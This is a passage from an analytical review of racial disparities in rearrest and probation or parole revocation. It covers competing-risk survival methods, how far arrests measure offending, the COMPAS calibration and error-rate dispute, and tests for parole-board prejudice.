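In the model, Black men in the group with the highest hidden risk of rearrest had about 2.5 times the weekly odds of revocation of those in the lowest-risk group. Among non-Black men, however, there was a low-risk group, 7% of the total, for whom judges almost never ordered revocation. Black men who would not have been rearrested within three years were nearly twice as likely to face revocation as comparable non-Black men.

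The probation rules were less useful because the hazard of revocation peaked about midway through the first year, when many of the people at highest risk had already been rearrested. Fee violations tended to come even later. Among Black men, those who couldn't pay their fees were less likely to be rearrested than those who could. In simulations, revoking probation for drug violations instead of unpaid fees caught 2 to 3 percentage points more of the Black men who would be rearrested, and 12 points fewer of those who would not.

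The racial gap in revocations arose because officers recorded violations at different rates for Black and non-Black probationers. For the same type of violation, officers were equally likely to recommend revocation for both groups, and judges were equally likely to agree. Rose concludes that the disparity comes more from the rules than from unequal enforcement, but acknowledges that these comparisons could miss a bias shared by all officers.

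Rhodes, Gaes and Sabol (2025), in *Studying Parole Revocation Practices*, are more favorable to revocation. They found that technical violations and minor crimes on parole were highly correlated with serious crimes, and argue that returning people to custody for these lesser offenses may prevent some serious ones. This is compatible with the North Carolina results, where violations also predicted rearrest overall. A correlation that is strong across a whole parole population could still be weaker among its Black members. Breaking a rule about drug use may also predict serious crime much better than breaking a rule about fees.

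### Returns to custody in Broward County

In their main Broward test, Han and colleagues censored people who returned to custody without a new offense. This could have distorted the result if those returns differed by race, so they repeated the analysis with a return to custody as a competing event, using the Aalen-Johansen estimator and the same shuffling of racial labels.

Among low-risk defendants, the cumulative incidence of rearrest was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black than for white defendants (adjusted p = 0.0005). This was the largest gap at any time during follow-up. No racial difference in returns to custody was detected at any risk level.

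A small difference in returns to custody could have gone undetected, but only a very large one could have produced the gap in rearrests. Suppose Black and white low-risk defendants had the same rearrest hazard, and no Black defendant returned to custody. About 40% of the white defendants would then have had to return to custody before any rearrest to lower their share rearrested over 27 months from 23% to 17%. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference that large.

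The low-risk gap therefore reflects a higher rate of rearrest among Black defendants who were still free. The check does not show whether the people who went back to custody would have differed by race in their risk of rearrest had they stayed free.

### Competing events and fairness in prediction models

Developers who train a risk score on survival data have to make the same choice about competing events. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove a simple formula for the error when a model censors them. Let F be the probability of the event by time t if no competing event could occur, and F₁ the cumulative incidence. Then

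(F − F₁) / F = P(a competing event comes first | the event would otherwise occur by t)

In the example with equal rearrest hazards, F is 45% for both groups. Censoring revocations therefore overstates the chance of rearrest before revocation by 4 percentage points in the first group (8% of F) and 10 in the second (23% of F). Jeanselme and colleagues call the difference between the groups' relative errors, here about 14 percentage points, a fairness gap. The formula describes the error of an actual model only if the competing events are independent, because otherwise censoring them does not estimate F correctly.

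The formula was tested on 25 simulated datasets of 30,000 people, using a Fine-Gray model and three kinds of neural network. Each model was also fitted in a second version that censored the competing event. The errors from censoring closely matched the formula at the end of follow-up, and they appeared in the neural networks too. A more flexible model does not correct the error if its training data treat the competing event as missing information.

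Their real data came from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 patients for more than 20 years. The event was cardiovascular disease, and death from other causes was the competing event:

| By the end of follow-up | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 35.3% | 18.9% |
| Death from another cause first | 18.9% | 16.8% |

US guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for patients over 40 with a ten-year risk of heart disease of at least 10%. Compared with a neural network that censored deaths, one that modeled them would have spared 1.8% of these patients unnecessary treatment, but it would have left untreated another 0.2% who went on to develop the disease. The overtreatment caused by censoring was 3.5 times as large for men as for women. Men died of other causes only slightly more often than women, so part of this difference may arise because men's higher risk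 of heart disease put more of them near the treatment threshold.

The evidence for a fairness benefit is weaker on other measures. Modeling deaths improved the accuracy of predicted probabilities more for patients aged 50 and over than for younger patients. But at ten years, the older group's Brier score, a measure of prediction error, improved by only 0.001, and that improvement varied by 0.003 between repeated splits of the data. The ranking of patients by risk hardly changed. The study did not compare racial groups.

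Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers always model competing events, but this advice needs care when the event is a rearrest, because people sent back to custody are usually released and can then be rearrested, whereas death permanently rules out an event such as heart disease. In the two-group example, a score that correctly predicted cumulative incidence would be lower for the second group, at 35% compared with 41%, only because officials send its members back to custody more often. If officials began to do so less often, the score would underestimate the group's rearrests.

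## Arrest records as a measure of offending

Police learn of only some offenses and make arrests for only some of those. A group's hazard of rearrest therefore depends both on how often its members offend and on how likely each offense is to lead to an arrest. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes* (Bushway, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the likely sources of racial disparities.

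### The offending rate and the chance of arrest

Suppose a person commits offenses at random times, at an average rate of λ a year, and each one has the same chance p of leading to an arrest. The hazard of arrest is then

h = λ × p

Two groups can offend at the same rate and still differ in time to rearrest. If people in both groups commit two offenses a year, but the chance of arrest for each offense is 15% in the first group and 20% in the second, the hazards of rearrest are 0.30 and 0.40 per year. The hazard ratio is 1.33, and the median times to rearrest are 2.3 and 1.7 years.

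The hazard ratio for rearrest is the ratio of the two groups' offending rates multiplied by the ratio of their chances of arrest per offense. Among low-risk defendants in Broward County, the crude Black-to-white hazard ratio was 1.35. If the chances of arrest were equal, Black defendants offended 35% more often. If the offending rates were equal, each offense by a Black defendant was 35% more likely to lead to an arrest. If Black defendants' chance of arrest per offense was 25% lower than white defendants', they offended 1.8 times as often. Arrest dates alone can't show which is true, however long the follow-up.

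The chance of being arrested for a given crime also varies between people. Criminologists have found a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each. Someone who commits 100 crimes a year with a 1% chance of arrest for each has the same hazard of arrest as someone who commits five with a 20% chance. Wrongful arrests also add to the hazard without any offense.

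### How enforcement can affect timing

Both the rate of offending and the chance that an offense leads to arrest can change after release. Suppose that everyone commits two offenses a year, and an offense leads to arrest 20% of the time under supervision and 15% of the time afterward. One group's supervision ends after 12 months and the other's after 24. The yearly hazards of rearrest are 0.40 for both groups in the first year, 0.30 and 0.40 in the second, and 0.30 for both in the third. A researcher might attribute the second-year gap to something that builds up slowly, such as lost housing, even though the groups differed only in length of supervision.

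Experiments provide limited evidence that supervision has a large effect on arrests. Castillo, Linardi and Petrie (2024), in *Recidivism and Barriers to Reintegration*, cite four studies in which more intensive supervision had no effect on new offenses and one in which it increased recidivism. The four null results could mean that officers detected few extra offenses, or that closer supervision deterred about as many offenses as it revealed.

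Outstanding warrants mostly affect the first months, because police can serve each one only once. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another leave jail with a warrant for an older matter, and police serve each warrant at a rate of 2 per year. If the hazard of arrest for new offenses is 0.30 per year in both groups, the hazard ratio for any arrest is 1.25 at release, 1.12 after six months and 1.05 after a year. ProPublica left out arrests for offenses before the screening and most arrests for missing court, so warrants probably explain little of the Broward gap. They could matter more in a study that counts every booking.

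When extra patrols begin in a neighborhood on a given date, people there are at different points after release, so the effect on a survival curve is spread out. An analyst who suspects such a change should plot arrests by calendar month as well as by time since release.

### Arrest chances by type of offense

The most detailed evidence on violent crime comes from Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

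| Offense | White offender | Black offender | Black-to-white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 0.92 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |

For every offense, police were less likely to arrest a Black offender. If the same disparities applied to people leaving jail, comparing rearrests for violence would understate or hide any higher rate of violent offending among Black people.

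Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but combining the two areas produces a 15-point gap. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders.

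This matters for studies that pool many places, such as the federal cohorts. Suppose everyone in a state commits reported assaults at the same rate, 51% of Black people and 5% of white people live in a city with Memphis's arrest rate, and the rest live in places with Nashville's. The Black-to-white hazard ratio for assault would then start at about 0.75, even though police in each place treat both groups alike. A Cox model can avoid this by giving each city its own baseline hazard, so it compares people only with others in the same city. A study of a single county, such as Broward, avoids most of the problem, though arrest rates can still differ between police agencies within the county.

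Fogliato and colleagues also adjusted for the circumstances of each crime and the characteristics of the police agency. After this adjustment, the odds of arrest were only 3% to 4% higher for white offenders in assaults and 27% higher in robberies, and did not differ significantly for murder or rape. But the estimates depended on which incidents were included. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, while the difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against treating any single estimate as the effect of race.

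They suggest that arrest rates may be lower in places with more Black offenders because police put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Differences in record-keeping could also contribute, since an agency that fails to report incidents without an arrest will appear to solve more of its cases. The records classify most Hispanic people as white, so the figures for white people combine Hispanic and non-Hispanic people.

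These percentages leave out crimes that police never heard about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police. If police make an arrest in half of the reported cases, the chance of arrest per offense is about 20%. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most of the violence in these data was between people of the same race. More frequent reporting could therefore partly offset the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. Reporting would have to be a third more common to offset a ratio of 0.75 completely.

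Drug and traffic offenses often have no victim to call the police, so arrests for them depend more on whom officers stop and search. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for such offenses. Arrest records in the same study can therefore make the racial gap in drug offending look larger than it is and the gap in assault look smaller.

### Victim surveys and self-reports

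Victims' descriptions of offenders provide a check on arrest records. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, white people were 60% of US residents in 2018 but 46% of those arrested for rape, robbery and assault, or 39% when less serious assaults are excluded. To assess how far such figures reflect involvement in crime, the bureau's *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compares arrests with victims' reports of offenders' race in a national survey.

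Fogliato and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons, the racial makeup of arrestees roughly matched that of offenders described by victims. Beck and Blumstein concluded in 2018 that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement. These findings are good evidence that the national racial gap in arrests for serious violence mostly reflects a gap in offending. They are weaker evidence about a particular county, because differences in the chance of arrest that favor one group in some places and the other group elsewhere can average out in national data. The victim survey also cannot cover drug offenses or other crimes without a victim.

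Self-reports cover offenses that victims do not report and police do not record. *Longitudinal predictors of weapon involvement in middle adolescence*, a study of British teenagers, found no difference in self-reported weapon involvement between ethnic minority groups and white teenagers. Other self-report studies have also tended to find few ethnic differences, while official British statistics show higher rates of offending among minorities. Unequal policing could explain this discrepancy, but groups may also differ in how much offending they admit.

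People can substantially underreport their arrests and charges. *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women* compared women's answers with official records. Only 14% said they had ever been charged with violence, but the records showed such charges for 27%. For theft, the women reported slightly more charges than the records showed. In *Youth recidivism*, about 10% of young people reported an arrest during two years of follow-up, while court records showed new charges for 35%. This difference is large, although some of it could reflect charges that did not involve an arrest.

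If one group admits to a smaller share of its offenses than another, its members could appear more likely to be arrested for each offense even when policing is equal. Suppose members of two groups each commit two offenses a year and have a rearrest hazard of 0.30 per year, but one group admits to 90% of its offenses and the other to 60%. Dividing the hazard by the number of admitted offenses gives arrest chances of 17% and 25% per offense, when the true figure is 15% for both.

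### Neighborhoods and low-risk people

If the racial gap in rearrest does reflect different offending, conditions after release may partly explain it. Jacobs and Skeem (2021), in *Neighborhood Risk Factors for Recidivism*, provide the evidence closest to the Broward result, because they also used COMPAS scores and found an effect mainly among low-risk people. They studied 2,218 people who started probation in San Francisco between 2011 and 2014 and followed them for up to 1,000 days. The event was a rearrest or a revocation, and 48% had one.

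They measured neighborhood disadvantage by poverty, income and unemployment. For disorder, they combined police records of drug crime with observations from Google Street View, such as graffiti and litter. Among people in the lowest third of risk scores, each standard deviation of disadvantage raised the hazard by 24%, and each standard deviation of disorder raised it by 35%. The effects were much smaller among high-risk people. These are the predictions for low-risk people after one year:

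| Neighborhood | Rearrested or revoked |
|---|---|
| Very low disadvantage | 13% |
| Very high disadvantage | 28% |
| Very low disorder | 11% |
| Very high disorder | 32% |

"Very low" and "very high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average, so few people live at either extreme. But a much smaller difference could account for the racial gap in Broward County. Han and colleagues found an adjusted Black-to-white hazard ratio of 1.25 among low-risk defendants there. If the San Francisco estimates applied in Broward, and Black defendants lived in neighborhoods one standard deviation more disadvantaged than white defendants did, the ratio would be 1.24. A difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation in disorder would produce a ratio of 1.25. The Broward files used in these studies contain no comparable neighborhood measures, so this explanation remains untested.

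In San Francisco, the hazard of rearrest for Black people was 1.57 times that for everyone else before adjustment, and 1.23 times after adjustment for risk category, age, sex and neighborhood. Jacobs and Skeem made all these adjustments at once, so the drop does not show how much neighborhood contributed.

These results may also partly reflect policing. Police probably patrol disorderly neighborhoods more heavily, and recorded drug crime depends on where officers look for drugs, so an offense in these neighborhoods could be more likely to lead to an arrest. Counting only arrests for new offenses gave a similar overall effect of disorder, so revocations don't explain it, but this check can't distinguish more offending from more detection. The study also covered only 38% of people starting probation, mainly because it required a local address and a COMPAS score.

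Other research has found weaker neighborhood effects. In *Recidivism in Context*, Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues combined 48 estimates of the effect of neighborhood disadvantage after accounting for other risk factors. The average odds ratio was about 1.03 and was not statistically significant. Disadvantage could still affect only low-risk people, since most of the studies did not test for this.

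*Neighborhood Influences on Violent Reoffending Risk in Released Prisoners* focused on people with psychiatric disorders. Violent reoffending was 7% more common for each standard deviation of lower neighborhood income, but the association disappeared when the researchers compared periods in the same person's life (rate ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.02). This suggests that people at higher risk of violence tended to live in poorer areas, and not that the areas made them violent. People who moved to a different neighborhood did no better than those who stayed.

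### Moving, housing and reentry support

*Hurricane Katrina gave former prisoners a fresh start in new cities* (Kirk, 2020) describes a study of people who left prison soon after Katrina destroyed many homes in New Orleans in 2005. Some of them had to settle elsewhere. Over eight years, an estimated 46% of those who moved to another parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) went back to prison, compared with 59% of those who returned home. The cumulative hazard was about 1.45 times as high for those who returned home.

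Kirk attributes the difference to leaving behind old criminal opportunities and associates. Concentrations of former prisoners may matter for the same reason. The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015) reports that Kirk also compared similarly poor neighborhoods and found that 34% of parolees were back in prison within a year where five in every 1,000 residents had recently left prison, compared with 22% where one in 1,000 had. Both studies measured returns to prison, which include returns for parole violations. Police would also be less likely to recognize someone who had moved to a new parish, which could lower the chance of arrest for each offense.

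Kirk, Barnes and colleagues (2017) later ran a small randomized trial in Maryland, described in *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*. They offered men leaving prison six months of free housing away from their home area. In the first version, the control group got free housing in their home area, and police rearrested nobody in either group within a year. In the second, the control group got no housing, and police rearrested 25% of the men offered a move and 57% of the controls.

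Those percentages are two men out of eight and four out of seven. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Only half of the men offered a move took the housing. Some moved to a county next to Washington, D.C., and the Maryland records could have missed an arrest in the city. All 30 participants were Black, so the trial could not compare racial groups.

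Reentry services are another possible way to change conditions after release. Doleac (2023), in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, notes that public policies can help or hinder reintegration after prison. In their Pittsburgh experiment, Castillo and colleagues tested whether people who used more support services would have fewer arrests. The provider offered mentoring, peer support, and help with clothing, identification, housing and jobs. Some clients were offered $50 for completing three more visits within a year, others were offered $50 for completing five, and a control group was offered no payment.

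The offers increased visits, especially among Black participants, but their effects on rearrest within three years were uncertain:

| Effect of the offer | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for three visits: extra visits | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| $50 for three visits: change in rearrest (standard error) | −9.3 points (7.4) | −0.4 points (5.3) |
| $50 for five visits: extra visits | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| $50 for five visits: change in rearrest (standard error) | −1.1 points (4.7) | +1.9 points (9.6) |

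None of the changes in rearrest is statistically significant. Castillo and colleagues then used the random offers to estimate that each extra visit reduced rearrest by 6.2 percentage points overall (standard error 3.6) and by 29.6 points for Black participants (standard error 12.4). The estimate for Black participants is hard to believe, because only about 30% of all participants would have been rearrested without extra visits. Dividing the 9.3-point reduction by the 1.9 extra visits gives about five points per visit.

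The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that support could reduce rearrests, but little evidence that it would narrow the racial gap. It also can't show what happens in the first weeks after release, because follow-up started when people enrolled, and some had been free for years by then. WFYI (2025) reports on a study in Indianapolis in which people who participated more in a reentry program were more likely to find work and less likely to receive a technical violation. The study found no direct effect on recidivism, although the pandemic had reduced participation.

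### Checks for unequal detection

An analyst can repeat the comparison for violent offenses, where arrests usually depend less on whom police choose to stop. If heavier drug enforcement caused the racial gap, the gap should shrink or disappear for these offenses. In Michigan, Black men had a higher hazard of rearrest than white men only for violent charges, which unequal drug enforcement can't explain. In the data of Fogliato and colleagues, 20% of simple assaults in Detroit led to an arrest, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, so the true gap in violence may have been larger than the measured one.

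The main difficulty with this check is the small number of violent rearrests. In San Francisco, about a fifth of the arrests were for crimes against people. If the same were true of the 901 rearrests in the low-risk Broward group, there would be about 180 violent rearrests to analyze, and a single test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.35. The analyst should keep people in the study after an arrest for a nonviolent offense, returning them to the risk set when they are released.

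Repeating the analysis for convictions removes arrests that did not hold up in court, but not the effects of unequal chances of arrest.

Analysts can next compare hazard ratios for time under supervision and time outside it, updating each person's status on the day it changes. A gap that exists only under supervision suggests that monitoring is a cause, especially if the gap is also absent among people of similar risk who were never supervised. However, people who complete supervision are a selected group, which excludes those whose supervision was revoked for a technical violation. Where police files record how each arrest began, analysts can also separate arrests that followed a victim's call from those that followed a stop.

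It is also useful to calculate how unequal detection would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose two groups offend equally, and police detect only certain offenses unequally. If those offenses make up a share s of the lower-risk group's arrests, the ratio of arrest chances for them must be

k = 1 + (HR − 1) / s

For the low-risk Broward group, this gives:

| Share of white arrests for offenses with unequal detection | Ratio needed for the adjusted gap of 1.25 | Ratio needed for the crude gap of 1.35 |
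|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 31% | 1.81 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 2.75 |

The 31% row uses the share of new arrests in San Francisco that were for drug offenses. If drug enforcement alone caused the adjusted gap, a drug offense by a Black defendant would have to be about 1.8 times as likely to lead to an arrest as one by a white defendant. If police were also 25% less likely to make an arrest for a Black defendant's violent offense, and violent offenses made up a fifth of white defendants' arrests, the ratio for drug offenses would have to be about 2.0.

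## What a difference in timing can show about bias

When police rearrest one racial group sooner than another, the cause may be a biased risk score, biased officials or unequal conditions after release. A researcher may also try to measure how much of the gap each cause accounts for. Researchers can make any of these claims about the same pair of survival curves, but each claim needs different evidence.

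### Calibration at every follow-up time

A risk score is calibrated by race if people with the same rating have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race. Most tests of calibration use a single period, such as two years. Survival curves extend the test to every period:

S(t | rating, Black) = S(t | rating, white), for every t

Groups with equal rearrest rates at two years can still have different rates earlier. If the imaginary groups A and B had the same rating, the score would be calibrated at two years but far off at six months. Northpointe promises only a two-year prediction in its guide, so an early mismatch would not contradict that claim. The mismatch would still matter to a judge deciding on release before trial, who is mainly concerned with the months until the trial.

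In Broward County, police rearrested Black defendants with low COMPAS ratings sooner than white defendants with low ratings. A judge who reads a low rating the same way for everyone will therefore underestimate the recorded risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. If COMPAS had added points to Black defendants' scores for no good reason, those who still got a low rating should have been lower-risk than white defendants with the same rating, and their survival curve should have fallen more slowly.

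Even if the curves had been equal, the score could still have been unfair. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance of rearrest and the other half has a 50% chance. A score that puts everyone at 30% is calibrated for the group, but it leaves out information that would have lowered the scores of half its members. A score calibrated to arrests also reproduces any unequal policing that led to those arrests.

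### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica argued that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants. It grouped defendants by whether they were rearrested, then compared their ratings. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had given a low rating to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

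Northpointe replied that the comparison should be between defendants with the same rating. According to Han and colleagues, the company defended the score's predictive parity, which amounts to calibration at two years. In ProPublica's own data, the positive predictive values were close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Both sides' figures come from the same eight numbers:

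| COMPAS rating | Black: not rearrested | Black: rearrested | White: not rearrested | White: rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
| Medium or high | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |

In the first column, ProPublica's error rate for Black defendants is 45% (805 out of 1,795). In the first row, police rearrested 35% of low-rated Black defendants (532 out of 1,522) and 29% of low-rated white defendants. COMPAS therefore wrongly gave a higher rating to more Black defendants, and it also understated the recorded risk of those it rated low. Both findings still hold after Barenstein's correction of the two-year file.

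The error rates differ because COMPAS gave higher ratings to a larger share of Black defendants. In the table, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high rating. If police had rearrested Black defendants at the same rate as white defendants with the same rating, the score would have been perfectly calibrated by race, but the Black false positive rate would still have been 45%. With the corrected rearrest rates, it would have been about 46%.

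The gap in rearrest among low-risk defendants slightly raises ProPublica's false positive rate for Black defendants, because each additional rearrest of a low-rated Black defendant leaves one fewer person whom COMPAS correctly rated low. If police had rearrested 29% of low-rated Black defendants instead of 35%, the false positive rate would have been about 43%.

Error rates also depend on the length of follow-up. On the day of release nobody has been rearrested, so the false positive rate is the share of defendants with a medium or high rating. In Han and colleagues' cohort, that was 58% of Black and 34% of white defendants. Because this 24-point gap exists before any rearrests, plotting the false positive rate over time cannot show when a gap in rearrest begins.

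ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses, the severity of the charge and later rearrest. This again compares the ratings of people with the same outcome. A calibrated score could produce the same result if it used other information that predicts rearrest and differs between the groups, such as answers to the questionnaire.

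Federal data show the same combination of calibration and unequal averages. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to set levels of supervision. Black and white offenders with the same score had essentially the same chance of arrest, but Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a cut-off that puts 25% of white offenders in the top band would put about 37% of Black offenders there.

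Criminal history accounted for 66% of the racial difference in the federal scores. Whether that makes the difference fair depends on how much the records reflect past policing, which cannot be determined from calibration.

The error rates matter most when courts detain people with higher ratings. Among defendants who would not have been rearrested, courts would then detain a much larger share of Black than white defendants, even with a calibrated score. This disparity is a strong reason to limit how courts use ratings, but it doesn't show that the rating exaggerates Black defendants' chance of rearrest.

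### Testing a parole board for prejudice

A parole board prejudiced against Black prisoners would demand stronger evidence of reform from them than from white prisoners. The Black prisoners it released would then be less likely to reoffend than the white ones, so police would rearrest them later and their survival curve would fall more slowly.

Average rearrest rates can't show whether a parole board uses different risk limits for different races. Suppose a board releases everyone whose risk of rearrest is 30% or less, whatever their race. Half of the white prisoners it releases have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%, for an average of 20%. Of the Black prisoners it releases, a quarter have a risk of 10% and three-quarters have a risk of 30%, for an average of 25%. The higher average makes the board seem to favor Black prisoners, although it uses the same limit for everyone. To detect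 prejudice, researchers need to compare people right at the limit, but they usually can't identify them.

Anwar and Fang (2012), in *Testing for Racial Prejudice in the Parole Board Release Process*, use the timing of release to find them. In Pennsylvania, judges set a minimum and a maximum sentence, and the parole board can release a prisoner at any point between the two. In Anwar and Fang's model, a prisoner is either rehabilitated and will not reoffend, or will reoffend at a constant hazard g. The board believes that the prisoner is rehabilitated with probability π, and each month without a prison incident raises π. It releases the prisoner as soon as the expected hazard, (1 − π)g, falls to a limit:

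(1 − π)g = (B − D) / C

B is the burden of holding someone for another month, C is the harm to the board from a new offense, and D is any extra reluctance to release people of a given race. Prejudice makes D larger, which lowers the hazard at release for that race. Everyone released strictly between the minimum and the maximum has just reached the limit, so the average person in this group is also the marginal one.

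These people then spend different lengths of time on parole. The probability of reoffending within s months is

(1 − π)(1 − e^(−gs)) ≈ (1 − π)g × s − (1 − π)g² × s²/2

This has the same form as a split model, in which a share π never reoffends. In a regression of reoffending on s and s², the coefficient on s estimates the hazard at release. Anwar and Fang compare this coefficient between racial groups.

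The test separates prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which a parole board uses race to predict risk. A board that did so accurately would keep members of one group longer, but everyone would have the same hazard of rearrest on release. This would not count as prejudice under the test, even though the board would be holding some prisoners longer because of their race.

The data covered 14,309 men whose maximum sentences ended by December 2001, and the board had released 45% of them between the minimum and the maximum. The results depend on the event:

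| Event on parole | White hazard, per 1,000 months at risk | Black minus white (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| New violent or sex crime | 1.0 | +0.5 (0.5) |
| Any new crime | 7.4 | +2.8 (0.9) |
| Any return to prison | 30.0 | +6.8 (1.7) |

A negative difference would suggest prejudice against Black prisoners. Anwar and Fang rely on the first row and conclude that there is no evidence of prejudice. The other two rows would suggest prejudice against white prisoners, as Mechoulan and Sahuguet found in an earlier study of returns to prison for any reason. However, parole officers have discretion over technical violations, so they could produce the same result by treating Black parolees more harshly.

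Anwar and Fang defined reoffending as a new violent or sex crime because only that definition fitted their model's other predictions. For example, the model predicts that people released at the minimum sentence are the least dangerous and those held to the maximum are the most. The 18-month rates of new violent or sex crime were 0.6% for people released at the minimum, 1.4% for those released between the two and 2.6% for those held to the maximum.

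But these crimes were rare: only about 1.3% of the men released before their maximum, roughly 120 people, committed one on parole, and the test could use only some of them. The 95% confidence interval for the Black–white difference in hazard runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 per 1,000 months. At the lower end, the Black hazard would be more than 40% below the white one, so the test cannot rule out substantial prejudice. Checks that require finding no difference are also easier to pass when events are rare.

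The assumption that the board releases people as soon as they reach the limit is also doubtful. After refusing parole, Pennsylvania's board usually waited six months to a year before the next review. Some prisoners would pass the limit long before then and would pose less risk on release than in the model. If the waits differed by race, the hazards of rearrest could differ even if the board was not prejudiced.

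The model also gives the probability of rehabilitation that the board required, about 60% for white prisoners and 82% for Black prisoners. Anwar and Fang's version of the expansion omits the division by two in the last term. Restoring it raises the figures to about 80% and 91%, though the estimate for white prisoners is extremely imprecise either way. This doesn't affect the main test, which uses only the coefficient on s.

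Bushway and colleagues found few independent estimates of how race affects parole decisions. A California report found no racial difference in the share of hearings that led to parole in 2019 and 2020. Huebner and Bynum found that, among young people convicted of serious offenses, Black people waited longer for release, but their model adjusted for only a limited set of characteristics.

Changes in officials' powers can provide clearer evidence than the curves alone. In Cook County, Illinois, Bushway and colleagues compared people who left prison with one, two or three years of supervision. The hazard of returning to prison dropped sharply when each group's supervision ended, while returns for new charges barely changed, so most of the drop must come from people no longer being returned for technical violations. If a racial gap in returns also closed when supervision ended, supervision would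 be the likely cause of the gap, but the published curves do not separate racial groups.

In 2000, Kansas ended supervision after prison for some people imprisoned for breaking probation rules. Sakoda found that returns to custody fell by 28.5 percentage points, from 35%, and that a 17-point gap between Black and white people disappeared. New convictions leading to prison did not measurably increase. Bushway and colleagues find this pattern hard to explain without some form of racial bias, but they note that the results are not direct evidence that officers treated Black people differently.

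Their definition of bias is broader than Anwar and Fang's. They call an outcome racially biased if it adds to a racial disparity and its costs to society exceed its benefits. A rule that sends people to prison for unpaid fees could meet this definition even if every officer applied it identically.

### The causal model behind the Broward test

Han and colleagues interpret the low-risk gap with a causal model whose main parts are race, the COMPAS rating, the time to rearrest or return to custody, and context (socioeconomic conditions and other influences). Context can affect the rating and the timing, and it is associated with race. The rating can also affect the timing, for example through decisions about bail or probation.

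The central assumption is that race has no direct effect on when someone is rearrested, so two people with the same context and rating would have the same chance of rearrest at every point in time, whatever their race.

The null hypothesis is that context has no direct effect on timing either. Race could then be related to rearrest only through the rating, so Black and white people with the same rating would have the same survival curve. Han and colleagues' theorem puts this as

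P(T > t | do(race), rating) = P(T > t | race, rating) = P(T > t | rating)

The notation do(race) means setting a person's race by a hypothetical intervention instead of observing it. If the null hypothesis and the rest of the model are true, researchers can work out from ordinary records what this intervention would do. The low-risk curves differ, so Han and colleagues reject the null hypothesis and conclude that context affects the timing of rearrest or return to custody.

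That conclusion follows from the model, but "context" has to include every influence on timing other than race and the rating. For example, if among people with a low rating, younger ones are rearrested sooner than older ones, the null hypothesis is already false. The test can detect such an influence only if it also differs by race among people with the same rating, so a significant result need not involve hardship after release.

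An imperfect score is enough to produce one. Suppose some people have a hazard of 0.10 a year and others 0.40, and the high-hazard people make up 30% of the white group and 50% of the Black group. The score gives a low rating to 80% of low-hazard people and 30% of high-hazard people, regardless of race. Conditions after release are the same for everyone. At release, the hazards are:

| Rating | White | Black | Hazard ratio |
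|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.142 | 0.182 | 1.28 |
| High | 0.280 | 0.333 | 1.19 |

The score makes the same mistakes for both races, but a larger share of the Black people with a low rating are in fact high-hazard. The ratio for the low rating is close to the adjusted 1.25 in Broward County, and the ratio for the high rating is smaller, as it was there. Han and colleagues suggest that the gap appears mainly at low risk because contextual conditions matter most for low-risk people. This example produces a similar pattern even though it includes no effect of contextual conditions.

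The comparison within exact scores and the adjustment for recorded characteristics make this account less likely to explain the whole gap. They cannot rule it out, because a score of 4 is still an imperfect measure of risk. The account also does not explain why more Black people would have a high hazard, which could be due to earlier hardship or policing.

Unequal policing only partly fits the model. If an officer stops a Black man and ignores a white man with the same record on the same street, perceived race directly affects the time to rearrest, which the central assumption rules out. Han and colleagues name differences in enforcement as a possible contextual cause, and that works for a neighborhood where police stop everyone more often. To cover the two men, context would have to include how police treat each person because of race, and context would then be partly an effect of race.

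Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show what the intervention on race would do. The theorem equates the intervention with the observed curves only when the null hypothesis is true. If we reject it, the observed gap could come entirely from the association between race and context. Han and colleagues say they cannot verify whether socioeconomic conditions are responsible, and recommend linking recidivism records to data on housing, jobs and support services.

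### Splitting a gap into pathways

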